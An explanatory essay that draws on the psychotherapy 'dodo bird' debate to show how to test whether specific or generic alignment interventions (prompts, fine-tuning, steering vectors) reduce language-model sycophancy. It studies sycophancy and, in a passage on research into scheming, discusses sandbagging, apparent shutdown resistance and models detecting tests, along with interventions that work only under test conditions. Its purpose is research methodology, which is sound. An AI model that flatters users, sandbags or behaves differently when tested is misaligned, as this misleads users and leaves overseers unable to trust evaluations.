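# Specific and generic alignment interventions: which work better, and how to test it

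## The psychotherapy dispute and the alignment question

An alignment intervention is anything people do to an AI model to bring its behaviour closer to what they intend. It may be a sentence added before the user's question, more training, or a change to the numbers inside the model while it runs. Different interventions often reduce the same fault, and their inventors explain the success in different ways. Psychotherapy researchers have faced a similar situation since the 1930s. Many kinds of therapy help people, though their theories conflict, and researchers still disagree about whether patients recover because of the particular techniques or because of things that nearly any serious therapy provides. Researchers have learned a good deal from this dispute about which comparisons can answer such a question, and much of it applies to AI models.

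### How the dodo bird verdict arose

In the 1930s, practitioners of psychoanalysis, treatment by persuasion and Christian Science could all cite cures. Rosenzweig (1936), in *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy*, argued that if therapies with contradictory theories all succeed, a cure is poor evidence for the theory behind it, because the factors at work may not be the ones the therapist has in mind. He suggested that psychoanalysis might succeed because the analyst unwittingly lets the patient unlearn old social habits. A successful analysis would then support Pavlov's theory of conditioning more than Freud's theory of the mind.

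Rosenzweig then suggested what the therapies might share, namely emotional release, the personality of a good therapist, and the steadying effect of any consistent system of ideas, true or not. He also thought that the parts of a personality depend on one another so closely that a therapist could start with any part and the change would spread to the rest. Researchers now call such shared features common factors.

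He opened the paper with a line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which the Dodo says after a group of wet animals have run about as they please until they are dry: "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." Rosenzweig assumed for the sake of exposition that therapies work equally well. He had no data showing this, and he called the assumption "not well-founded" because some treatments very likely suit some patients better than others.

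Four decades later, Lester Luborsky, Barton Singer and Lise Luborsky (1975), in *Comparative Studies of Psychotherapies*, reviewed trials comparing one therapy with another, graded each for quality, and counted how many had a statistically significant winner. The usual result was a tie. They attributed the ties to what therapies have in common, above all a helping relationship with a therapist, and took the Dodo's line as their verdict. They did not recommend assigning patients to therapies at random, however, noting that trials mostly measure how much patients improve and may miss differences in the kind of improvement.

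*The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* (Sanders, 2026) explains in its history of the dispute that counting ties is a weak method, because small trials can easily miss real differences. By one estimate that Sanders cites, trials in many areas of clinical psychology were so small that they would miss a small true effect four times in five, and even a large one about one time in five. We would expect a long run of ties from such trials whether the therapies were equal or modestly different.

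The dodo bird verdict holds that credible psychotherapies do about equally well. Common factors theory attributes their effects mainly to features they share. People who accept one usually accept the other, but the verdict doesn't imply the theory, since two therapies could reach equal results through different techniques that happen to be equally powerful.

Researchers on the other side credit the specific ingredient, the part of a treatment that its theory says makes it effective. For a phobia, that might be meeting the feared object in gradual steps. Many of these researchers came from behaviour therapy. The psychologist Hans Eysenck argued in 1952 that patients in psychoanalytic and eclectic therapies recovered no more often than people recover on their own. Sanders notes that Eysenck did not count behaviour therapy as psychotherapy, so his attack on psychotherapy was a claim that one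 kind worked better than the rest. The behaviour therapists Rachman and Wilson objected in 1980 that the verdict would leave clinicians telling every patient to seek any therapy whatever, which they called "absurd".

Part of the dispute concerned which therapies should be compared. Some trials had compared a favoured therapy with a weak one that nobody expected to succeed. Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, therefore included only bona fide treatments, which providers deliver properly and intend to work, and excluded those that researchers include only for comparison. They identified bona fide treatments by features such as trained therapists, a basis in psychological principles and a published manual.

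Trial results may also reflect an allegiance effect, the tendency of studies to favour the treatment that the researchers believe in or devised. *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) found that researchers' allegiances correlated with the outcomes of their trials.

Researchers in this dispute usually compare therapies by the effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. A 2002 review, *The Dodo bird verdict is alive and well*, put the average gap between active therapies at d = 0.20, which most researchers call small. But by Sanders's conversion, a gap of that size means roughly one additional good outcome for every nine patients who receive the better therapy instead of the worse one, or tens of thousands of people in a national health service. The dispute remains open partly because the two sides can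 disagree about whether such a small gap matters.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

The running example of a fault to correct is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For example, a manager whose colleague has missed a deadline suspects sabotage, without evidence, and asks a chatbot to help write a complaint. The chatbot first replies that a late report does not prove bad intent. The manager writes back, "I need you to take my side", and the chatbot now describes the delay as deliberate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) lists the harms that earlier research has linked to sycophancy, including misinformation, dependence and overconfidence.

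A language model produces text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on the text it receives, its weights (the billions of numbers fixed in training) and its activations (the temporary numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes the text). An intervention can change any of the three.

Prompting changes the text a model receives. A developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tried this on eight current models in ten-turn conversations, with another language model playing a persistent user. GPT-6-Astra gave way to the user in 27.4% of the sycophancy scenarios under a plain baseline prompt, and in 3.1% under a prompt that told it to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in the other seven models too. But the replies also grew colder. In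 scenarios that tested whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings, GPT-6-Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A study that scored only sycophancy would have found a clear improvement and missed the loss of warmth.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples, which here might be conversations where the assistant politely holds to a correct answer under pressure. Each example adjusts the model's weights slightly to make similar replies more probable, and the change persists after training without special instructions in the prompt. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

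Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights as they were and changes the activations while the model runs. The basic operation is one addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers at a chosen layer, v is a list of the same length (a vector) that represents a direction of change, and α is a number that sets the strength of the change and whether it goes along v or against it. The altered list h' then passes to the next layer, and the computation continues as usual.

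The difficulty is finding a useful v. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages a model's activations over examples of a behaviour and subtracts the average over examples of its opposite. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy vector this way in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, using about 2,000 questions, each with one answer that agreed with the user and one that did not. Their vector points towards sycophancy, so a negative α reduces it. Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to break a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept.

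Steering can have large effects. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports lower sycophancy in all 30 set-ups tested, with one version of Llama 3.1 falling from 76.5% to 24.3%. In Kelkar and colleagues' experiment, a user posing as John Locke argued that all knowledge comes from experience. The unsteered model called it "an honor to converse with such an influential mind" and sided with him. With a vector for the role of a sceptic added, it respectfully disagreed. But steering did not change the model's pick in a forced choice between two answers on that question, so in this instance it changed the model's manner without changing its measured opinion. Too large an α breaks a model, and one overdriven vector left another model repeating a single phrase about truth.

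### Three meanings of "specific" and "generic"

People who ask whether specific interventions work better than generic ones may be asking about any of three contrasts, and answering the question for one does not answer it for the others.

People who ask whether specific or generic interventions work better may be asking about the target. An intervention can target a single failure, such as sycophancy, or good conduct broadly, as when a developer trains a model on many examples of honest and considerate behaviour. To compare them, a researcher applies the narrow intervention to one copy of the model and the broad one to another, then tests both copies for sycophancy and for faults that neither intervention targeted. The narrow intervention might reduce sycophancy more than the broad one but do worse on all the other faults.

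They may instead be asking about the cause. In this sense, which is closest to the psychotherapy dispute, an effect is specific if it comes from the named ingredient and generic if any similar intervention would have produced it. Testing this requires something like a placebo. Researchers use an active control, which matches the tested intervention in everything except its specific ingredient. A therapy trial might give the control group the same number of hours with an equally warm therapist who leaves out the technique. For steering, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used vectors of equal length pointing in random directions, and vectors computed from the real examples after shuffling the labels that marked which answers showed the behaviour. If a shuffled vector reduces sycophancy as much as the real one, the reduction does not come from the information about sycophancy.

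The question may instead be whether a specialised method does better than an ordinary baseline that anyone could try first, usually a prompt. The right comparison is then with the best prompt that comparable effort can produce, since beating a random vector would not answer this question. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. Prompts did better than more elaborate methods at aligning models' internal representations with human judgments of which things are similar in kind, but had no such advantage for judgments of size.

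One experiment can give different answers depending on which sense is meant. Kelkar and colleagues tested their purpose-built sycophancy vector alongside vectors for general roles, such as a judge or a sceptic, that other researchers had extracted without any data about sycophancy. In the model Qwen 3 32B, three of these role vectors reduced sycophancy on average nearly as much as the purpose-built one, so targeting sycophancy specifically added little in that model. But random vectors also reduced sycophancy somewhat, so it is unclear how much of either kind of vector's effect came from its content. The experiment also had no prompting condition, so it can't show whether a developer should use steering at all.

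### Splitting an effect into its parts

The contrast between a named ingredient and a placebo has a simple arithmetic. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 40% |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 28% |
| Targeted fine-tuning | 22% |

Targeted fine-tuning here means training on conversations in which the assistant holds to a correct answer under pressure. Neutral fine-tuning uses the same amount of training and the same number of conversations, matched for length and style, but on subjects where no user pushes for a particular answer. The total effect of targeted training is the difference from no intervention, 40 − 22 = 18 percentage points. The non-specific effect is the difference between no intervention and neutral training, 40 − 28 = 12 points. The specific effect is the remaining 28 − 22 = 6 points.

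A researcher who compared only the top and bottom rows would report a drop of 18 points and would probably credit all of it to the lessons in holding firm, though 12 of those points would have come without them. Those 12 points are still a real benefit, because a user who gets fewer flattering answers is better off whatever the reason, just as a patient who recovers through a good relationship with a therapist has really recovered. A developer deciding whether to use the training may care only about the full 18 points. The 6 points due to the lessons matter to anyone who wants to know whether the theory behind the training is right, or whether writing special examples was worth the expense.

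The 6-point difference is also harder to measure than the 18-point one. With a separate set of 200 test questions in each condition, its standard error would be a little over 4 points, so chance could easily produce a 6-point gap. The 18-point difference would be about four times its standard error. A study large enough to show that an intervention works can therefore be far too small to show why.

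Training that is not aimed at sycophancy can still change it. Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, a small open model, before and after the stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sycophancy rose from 71.4% to 91.8% on questions about users' opinions, but fell from 65.9% to 53.4% on a test of whether the model abandoned correct answers when users pushed back. This training changed the model much more than any neutral control would, and the training data contained traces of sycophancy, so the result is only a rough guide to non-specific effects. Still, it suggests that these effects can be large, and that they can increase sycophancy on one measure while reducing it on another.

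The split also depends on the control. If some of the neutral conversations showed an assistant correcting a user's mistake, the control would have included part of the specific ingredient, and the 6 points would shrink. If the neutral conversations were dull or badly written, the 6 points would grow for reasons unrelated to holding firm. Psychotherapists have the same trouble deciding what a therapy without its technique should contain. AI researchers have one advantage, since they can run every condition on identical copies of a model, which nobody can do with a patient.

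Suppose, again with invented figures, that steering also reduces sycophancy from 40% to 22%, while random vectors of equal length reduce it only to 36%. Steering and targeted fine-tuning would then tie in a head-to-head test, at 18 points each, but 14 of steering's points would be specific, against 6 of fine-tuning's. Someone who saw only the final scores would reach the Dodo verdict, that both work equally well, and conclude that they must work by some shared means. That conclusion would be wrong, because most of steering's effect would come from its named ingredient, compared with only a third of fine-tuning's.

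## Theory: why different interventions might produce equal results

If a prompt and a steering vector reduce sycophancy equally, they may work in the same way, but psychotherapy researchers have proposed at least four other explanations for ties between treatments. Researchers can rarely tell which explanation is right from final scores alone, so they have to look at what else each one predicts.

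### Five explanations of a tie

Stiles, Shapiro and Elliott (1986), in *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent?*, pointed out that calling therapies equivalent can mean that patients do equally well, that therapists behave alike, or that patients change through the same mechanism. Recordings of sessions suggested that therapists do not behave alike. In one study, prominent therapists from three schools followed their own school's rules in 80% to 90% of what they said, and the three sets of rules conflicted sharply. Different behaviour could still produce the same change in patients.

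Treatments for depression may offer an example of such a shared cause. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches patients to question negative thoughts, while behavioural activation gets them to do more rewarding things. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* raises the possibility that both work by reducing negative thinking. If so, negative thinking should fall before mood improves in both therapies, and preventing that fall should stop both from working.

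The two therapies might instead work through different mechanisms that are similarly effective. *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument* (DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons, 2005) gives the example of antidepressants. Most older tricyclic drugs are thought to act on noradrenaline, and the newer SSRIs on serotonin. The two classes work about equally well, yet hardly anyone concludes that both work by some non-specific means. If this explanation is right, blocking one treatment's mechanism would weaken that treatment but not the other.

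Unrelated mechanisms might produce equal results once by chance, but a long series of ties would be a strange coincidence unless something evened out the results. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) suggested in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* that because depression affects a person's thoughts, behaviour and relationships together, a therapy that improves any one of them may also improve the rest, much as Rosenzweig had supposed.

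Some interventions may appear equal only because the measure is too coarse. For example, if the prompt that made GPT-6-Astra colder and a gentler intervention had the same sycophancy score, a researcher who scored only sycophancy would miss the difference in warmth. If so, differences will appear once researchers measure more outcomes or measure the same one more finely.

Treatments can also appear equal because trials are too small to detect a difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, each group needs roughly 16/d² patients, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many patients. Cuijpers and colleagues put the smallest difference that matters to patients with depression at about d = 0.24, which takes 548 patients in total to detect. In 46 trials that compared CBT with another therapy for depression, the average was 52 patients. A trial of that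 size can reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.79 or more, which is very large for two serious treatments. If small samples explain the equal results, the results of small trials should vary widely, and a consistent difference should appear as researchers run larger trials or pool existing ones. Researchers need an equivalence test to establish equality, because a non-significant result is not enough.

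Finally, a treatment may help some people and harm others, so that the average hides both effects. *Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions* (Siegel, Gullestad Binder and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which 100 patients had weekly therapy for a year. Therapists encouraged about half of them to explore their reactions to the therapist. The other patients had similar therapy without this technique, and on average they did just as well. But women with a history of unstable, one-sided relationships gained a great deal from the technique, while men with a history of good relationships did slightly worse with it. The researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.10 for subgroups, so the pattern could be due to chance. If it is real, it should recur in new patients, but Stiles and colleagues noted that earlier searches for good matches between patients and therapies had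 produced few findings that held up.

### The contextual model and its rivals

The most developed common factors theory is the psychologist Bruce Wampold's contextual model. As Cuijpers and colleagues describe it, patient and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways. First, the patient has a relationship with a caring person, which is valuable in itself, especially to someone who lacks good relationships elsewhere. Second, the patient gains hope, because the therapist offers a credible explanation of the problem and things to do about it. Third, those things tend to be good for people. A patient might benefit from repairing a friendship or learning a more helpful way of thinking, even if the therapist's theory of the disorder is wrong.

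The psychiatrist Jerome Frank proposed much of this in 1961. He called the explanation a "myth" and the procedure that follows from it a "ritual". In Wampold's version, the ritual matters partly because it makes the explanation convincing, so a therapy with no techniques should do badly.

The rival view, which Wampold calls the medical model, is that a technique works by repairing a particular fault. DeRubeis and colleagues defended it with cases where one therapy worked better than another plausible one. For instance, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who faced their fears without performing their rituals improved more than patients who learned to relax. If techniques repair specific faults, we should expect differences like this wherever a technique fits a disorder especially well. Equal results remain possible, since two techniques might repair different faults equally well.

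The contextual model makes the riskier prediction that all bona fide therapies should do about equally well, and that results should vary between trials no more than chance would produce. Some pooled results fit this and others do not. Defenders of the model reply that in the exceptions, the therapy that did worse was not bona fide, or the researchers favoured the one that did better. Cuijpers and colleagues note that nobody has checked this systematically across all the pooled results. The reply is reasonable if judges rate the therapies before they know the results, but if they rate them afterwards, almost no result could count against the model.

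Supporters also point to the relationship between therapist and patient. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotherapy Works*, cite a summary of 295 studies in which the quality of this relationship correlated with outcome at about 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variation in patients' outcomes. This correlation doesn't establish that a good relationship improves outcomes, because patients who are already improving may warm to their therapists. Flückiger and colleagues report that in early sessions the relationship and the improvement seem to influence each other. Cuijpers and colleagues concluded that no common or specific factor had yet been proven to cause recovery.

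McAleavey and Castonguay (2015), in *The Process of Change in Psychotherapy*, reject the choice between the two camps because they think common factors need some technique to work through. A good working relationship, for example, includes agreement on goals and tasks, and a therapist without any theory has none to propose. They cite a 1974 experiment in which one technique for snake phobia worked better with a warm therapist than with a cold one. A similar 1979 experiment with a different technique found the opposite. Nobody knows why, but the value of warmth may depend on the technique.

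If the parts of a treatment interact, it may be impossible to assign each part a fixed percentage of the effect. Suppose a warm manner alone lowers an anxiety score by 4 points, a technique delivered coldly lowers it by 3, and the two together lower it by 12. The extra 5 points come from the combination, and no calculation can assign them to warmth or to technique. A well-known pie chart from 1992 attributes 30% of patients' improvement to common factors and 15% to specific techniques, but Cuijpers and colleagues point out that these figures were rough impressions of the literature.

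### Possible common factors in a language model

A feature that many treatments share may not help patients. McAleavey and Castonguay give the example of the 45- or 50-minute session, which is standard in many therapies although nobody has shown that its length helps. A common factor in language models would have to be something that several interventions change and that itself reduces the fault. There are at least three candidates, all of them hypotheses.

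One reason a prompt and a steering vector might work equally well is that both use the model's existing ability to follow instructions. Developers train assistants to do as users and developers ask, so a model that flatters people by default may already be able to stop on request. A user or developer can make that request in a prompt, and a steering vector might produce the same internal state without the words. This explanation would be less plausible if steering worked just as well in a copy of the model saved before it learned to follow instructions, while the prompt had little effect on that copy. A researcher could also measure how the prompt changes the model's activations, cancel that change, and test whether steering still works. If it does, steering does not depend on that change.

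Prompts, fine-tuning and vectors might also produce equal results because they all strengthen the model's trained assistant character. A language model can write in many voices, and developers train it to reply by default as a helpful and honest assistant. A shift towards this character would help to explain why retraining on harmless examples can restore good behaviour in a model whose behaviour worsened after training on bad ones.

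The hypothesis that interventions work by strengthening the assistant character could be tested on SmolLM3, the small model that Yang and colleagues studied. Training it as an assistant made it more likely to echo users' opinions but less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure. An intervention that works by strengthening the assistant character should produce roughly the same pattern in that model, so one that reduced both kinds of sycophancy would be evidence against the hypothesis. The success of Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors is also some evidence against it, since a sceptic or a judge is not the default assistant.

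Different interventions might produce equal results simply because they all disrupt the model, whatever their design. To echo a user's opinion, a model must represent the opinion, carry it through later layers and use it to shape the reply. Almost any disturbance might interrupt this process. If so, random vectors should work about as well as carefully made ones, and in Kelkar and colleagues' experiment they did have some effect.

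Reversing the vector can test whether it works only by disrupting the model. If adding it reduces sycophancy and subtracting it increases sycophancy, disruption cannot be the whole explanation, because damage should not depend on direction in that way. On two-choice questions with balanced answer order, severe disruption should also push the rate of sycophantic answers towards 50%, so a fall from 80% to 20% would need another explanation.

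### How far the comparison with therapy holds

The comparison between alignment interventions and psychotherapies is an analogy, so equal results among psychotherapies are no evidence that prompts and steering vectors will perform equally well. In online discussions of alignment, people have suggested asking psychotherapists how to guide a model's behaviour, and have likened steering to electrical stimulation of the brain. Those suggestions borrow ideas about treatment, but the dodo bird dispute is more useful as a record of the mistakes researchers make when comparing treatments.

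*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for borrowing lessons of this kind. It compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it, and that one celebrated "sentence" of 16 signs was a jumble of requests for an orange.

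Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of good controls. In one experiment, researchers told models to answer questions on dangerous subjects incorrectly, and the models did. The researchers warned of models that hide their abilities, but the result is what we would expect from models that follow instructions. In another experiment, researchers told a model both to finish a task and to shut itself down, and treated its wavering as a sign that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues proposed a control in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the wavering has little to do with survival.

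Their argument does not require language models to resemble chimpanzees, because it concerns mistakes the researchers made. They conceded one weakness in the comparison. AI models improve quickly, so a study with every possible control might appear too late to be useful. The comparison with therapy has the same weakness, because two interventions that work equally well in one model may not do so in its successor.

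In other respects, models are much easier to study than patients. Researchers can run every condition on identical copies of a model and reset it after each question. They can therefore repeat a question enough times to average out randomness, then see which questions the model answers better after each intervention and which it answers worse. This makes it fairly easy to find opposite effects that cancel out in the average.

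Researchers can also set the dose exactly, but the strength of a vector, the number of training examples and the wording of a prompt have no common unit. One possible common measure is off-target KL, which measures how far an intervention shifts a model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts. Sample size remains a problem in a different form. Researchers can learn a lot about one model by asking it ten thousand questions, but it is still a single subject, and another model may respond differently.

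The contextual model applies poorly to language models. A steering vector involves no caring relationship with a therapist, and it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to improve because it expected to.

A model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which models did better than chance when asked to tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations. They object that sorting transcripts is different from knowing that a test is under way. To compare interventions, it is enough to check whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. An intervention that works only on such prompts will score well but fail in ordinary use.

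The choice of test questions can also favour one intervention. Researchers don't invent the problems that patients bring to a trial, but a researcher who devises a steering vector may write a set of sycophancy questions, compute the vector from some of them and test it on the rest. The vector may then capture the format of the questions as well as the sycophancy, which gives it an advantage over a prompt whose author never saw the questions. Using questions written by someone who worked on neither intervention would remove that advantage.

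## Trials comparing one psychotherapy with another

In a head-to-head trial, researchers randomly assign patients with the same problem to one of two therapies and compare their outcomes. *Comparative effectiveness of short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy* (Malkomsen, Wilberg and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 100 depressed patients at two public clinics in Oslo. Half were assigned to up to 19 sessions of CBT and half to up to 28 sessions of short-term psychodynamic therapy, which helps patients see how past experience and hidden feelings contribute to their present troubles. Interviewers who did not know which therapy each patient was assigned rated the patient's depression before treatment and again after 28 weeks. On a scale where 7 or less is normal, the average score fell from 18.3 to 9.9 with CBT and from 17.9 to 11.0 with psychodynamic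 therapy.

The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of either fall was due to therapy. Depression often lifts by itself, and a sympathetic listener may help whatever the method. But these influences should be about equally strong in both groups, so subtracting one group's improvement from the other's largely removes them. The result compares two whole treatments, including their different lengths. The CBT group improved by 1.5 points more (d = 0.27), while the psychodynamic group did better on a questionnaire about coping with work and social life (d = 0.39). Neither difference was statistically significant.

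This does not show that the two therapies are equally good. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 4.25 points in favour of CBT (d ≈ 0.77) to 1.26 points in favour of psychodynamic therapy (d ≈ 0.23). Malkomsen and colleagues read their results as support for equal effectiveness, but acknowledge that the trial was too small to test whether one therapy was no worse than the other.

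### Pooling the trials

Meta-analysis narrows the range by combining many trials. The analyst converts each result to d, so that trials with different questionnaires can go into one calculation, and usually takes a weighted average:

average d = Σ(dᵢ / vᵢ) / Σ(1 / vᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the difference found in trial i, and vᵢ is its variance, which measures how much the result could vary by chance. With n patients in each group, vᵢ is about 2/n, so a trial with 200 patients per group counts four times as much as a trial with 50.

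In the first large meta-analysis of psychotherapy, *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies* (1977), Smith and Glass calculated 833 effect sizes from 375 studies, most of which compared a therapy with no treatment. The average treated patient ended up 0.68 standard deviations better off than the average untreated one, and better off than 75% of the untreated group.

Average effect sizes seemed to differ a good deal between types of therapy. Systematic desensitisation, in which patients relax while imagining what they fear in gradual steps, averaged about 0.9. Psychodynamic therapy averaged about 0.6, and Gestalt therapy only 0.25, though that figure came from just eight studies. When Smith and Glass grouped the therapies into two broad classes, behavioural therapies averaged about 0.8 and the rest about 0.6.

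But these averages came largely from different studies. Researchers testing behavioural therapies measured results about two months after treatment, compared with about five months for the other therapies, and relied more on subjective measures, which tend to show larger effects. Smith and Glass therefore looked at the roughly 50 studies that had tested both kinds of therapy against the same untreated group. In those studies, the advantage of behavioural therapy shrank by about two thirds, from 0.2 to 0.07, with a standard error of 0.06.

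Smith and Glass concluded that the differences between types of therapy were negligible, but their figures are also consistent with a true gap of nearly 0.2. The uncertainty was probably larger than the standard error suggests, because many of the 119 differences they averaged came from the same studies. The behavioural and non-behavioural classes they compared were also very mixed. For example, rational-emotive therapy, a forerunner of CBT, counted as non-behavioural.

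### How Wampold and colleagues tested the verdict

Wampold and colleagues wanted to test therapies against each other without sorting them into classes or including weak comparison treatments. The reviewers in one earlier meta-analysis had warned that 8 of the 13 studies of "dynamic-humanistic" therapy used something close to a straw man.

They searched six journals for trials published between 1970 and 1995, and kept a comparison only if both therapies were bona fide. The therapist needed at least a master's degree, and had to meet the patient and adapt the treatment to him or her, so a tape of relaxation instructions did not qualify. The problem had to be one for which people might reasonably seek therapy, which ruled out experiments on how long volunteers could hold a hand in cold water. The treatment also had to meet two of four further conditions:

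- the article cited an established approach to therapy
- it described the therapy in terms of psychological processes
- the therapists followed a manual
- the article named the active ingredients and cited work on them

At least two raters had to agree that a therapy qualified. This left 277 comparisons, counting results at the end of treatment and at follow-up separately.

The sign of d is arbitrary in these comparisons, which made them hard to average. In a trial of therapy against no treatment, a positive d naturally means that therapy helped, but in a trial of two therapies, the sign depends on which one the analyst subtracts from the other. Suppose therapy A beats B by 0.5 in one trial, and C beats D by 0.5 in another. An analyst who records the first result as A minus B and the second as D minus C will get +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero even though both trials found a substantial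 difference.

Wampold and colleagues therefore gave the differences random signs and looked at their spread. If all bona fide therapies are equally effective, the results should cluster around zero and vary only as much as chance would make them. If some therapies are better than others, there should be too many large differences in both directions. The test statistic is essentially

Q = Σ(dᵢ² / vᵢ)

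Squaring each difference removes its sign, and dividing by the variance compares it with what chance would produce. If there is no true difference, each term averages about 1, and 277 comparisons should give a Q of about 276, one less than the number of comparisons. The actual Q was 241, so the results varied no more than chance would predict. When the researchers used only the last measurement from each trial and allowed for trials with three therapies, they had 136 effects and a Q of 137, almost exactly what equal therapies would produce.

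To find an upper bound, they made every difference positive and averaged again. The result was between 0.18 and 0.21, depending on which data they included. This method must exaggerate the true differences, because chance alone makes two equally good therapies look different. With 50 patients in each group, two identical therapies would differ by about 0.16 on average, ignoring the sign.

Wampold and colleagues also tested two predictions that should hold if some therapies work better than others, and neither held. The first was that later trials would find larger differences, because research methods had improved. The second was that very different therapies would produce more unequal results than similar ones. Six senior psychologists rated how alike each pair of therapies was, and their ratings did not predict the size of the difference in results.

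To combine several outcome measures from the same trial, Wampold and colleagues assumed that the measures correlated at 0.5. If the true correlations were lower, their test overestimated the variation due to chance, which would have made real differences harder to detect.

### CBT and the symptoms it treats

Tolin (2010), in *Is cognitive-behavioral therapy more effective than other therapies?*, also included only bona fide treatments, but compared CBT specifically with other therapies, so each difference could be counted for or against CBT. In 26 trials with 1,981 patients, CBT reduced the main symptoms more than the other therapies did, by d = 0.22 at the end of treatment and 0.47 six months later. The advantage was 0.43 for anxiety disorders and 0.21 for depression, with no significant difference for other disorders. CBT outperformed psychodynamic therapy, but not interpersonal or supportive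 therapy. Trials by researchers with more allegiance to CBT tended to find larger advantages, but CBT's advantage remained after adjusting for allegiance.

The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British group that appraised published reviews, called these conclusions tentative. Tolin had made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so some results could be due to chance. Unpublished trials with null results could also have overturned the finding about outcomes at the end of treatment.

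The result for anxiety also depended on what counts as CBT. Wampold, Flückiger and colleagues, who defend equivalence, point out in their critique *In pursuit of truth* (2017) that the result came from only four studies. Tolin had counted as CBT two trauma treatments that other researchers classify differently, which excluded trials comparing them with CBT. In a reanalysis, *Cognitive-behavioral therapy versus other therapies* (2013), experts in CBT classified the treatments, and CBT showed no advantage for anxiety disorders. Tolin then reanalysed those trials and again found an advantage, but he had mistaken a standard error for a standard deviation in one study, which inflated its effect tenfold. After correction, the advantage on the symptoms treated was 0.14 and not significant.

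Marcus and colleagues (2014) repeated the 1997 analysis on trials published in the same six journals from 1997 to 2012. They separated primary outcomes, mainly the symptoms under treatment, from secondary ones such as quality of life. The verdict that therapies work equally well did not hold for primary outcomes, where the 50 comparisons gave a test statistic of 107, about twice what chance would produce. For secondary outcomes, the statistic was 44 for 38 comparisons, which chance could easily explain.

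They also found a way to estimate how much chance inflates the upper bound. Randomly assigned groups have no true difference before treatment, so any gap between them at that point is due to chance. The average absolute gap was 0.11 before treatment, and afterward it was 0.29 on primary outcomes and 0.19 on secondary ones. In their critique, Wampold and colleagues subtract 0.11 from the later figures to get 0.18 and 0.08. But this removes too much, because chance sometimes reduces a true difference instead of enlarging it. The average true difference on primary outcomes is therefore more likely to be between 0.18 and 0.29.

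Defenders of equivalence reply that differences of this size hardly matter. Flückiger and colleagues cite d = 0.25 as a threshold for clinical relevance in anxiety and mood disorders, though they call it somewhat arbitrary. The range from Marcus and colleagues' data includes values above and below that threshold. The advantage of CBT was smaller, at 0.16 on primary outcomes and 0.07 on secondary ones.

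Wampold and colleagues also argue that symptoms of one disorder are a poor measure of recovery. More than 90% of people with social phobia have at least one other disorder. A treatment might also relieve one set of symptoms without making life much better, just as a drug might lower blood pressure without preventing heart attacks. This is a good reason to measure more than symptoms, but a patient who seeks help for panic attacks presumably wants fewer of them. A treatment that reduces panic attacks more has an advantage, even if a general questionnaire doesn't detect it.

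Marcus and colleagues took a position between the two camps. The largest differences in their data came from focused treatments for specific symptoms such as tics and panic attacks, and they thought it would be irresponsible to withhold those treatments. For most other patients, they doubted the choice of treatment manual would matter much.

### Averaging across disorders

Critics of the verdict object that it averages across disorders, while each patient seeks treatment for a particular one. They most often cite exposure treatments, in which patients face what they fear, for phobias and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Even Smith and Glass found signs that the better therapy depends on the patient and the disorder. Their statistical model predicted that behavioural therapies would do better than psychodynamic therapy for a bright 20-year-old with a simple phobia, but that psychodynamic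 therapy would do better than desensitisation for a typical 30-year-old patient at a mental health clinic.

An overall test can easily miss a few real differences between therapies. Suppose that 10 of the 277 comparisons in the 1997 analysis involved a true difference of d = 0.5, in trials with 25 patients per group, and that the therapies in the other 267 were equally effective. Each of the 10 would add about 3 to Q, for a total of about 31. Chance alone gives Q a standard deviation of about 23, so the test would miss these differences more often than not.

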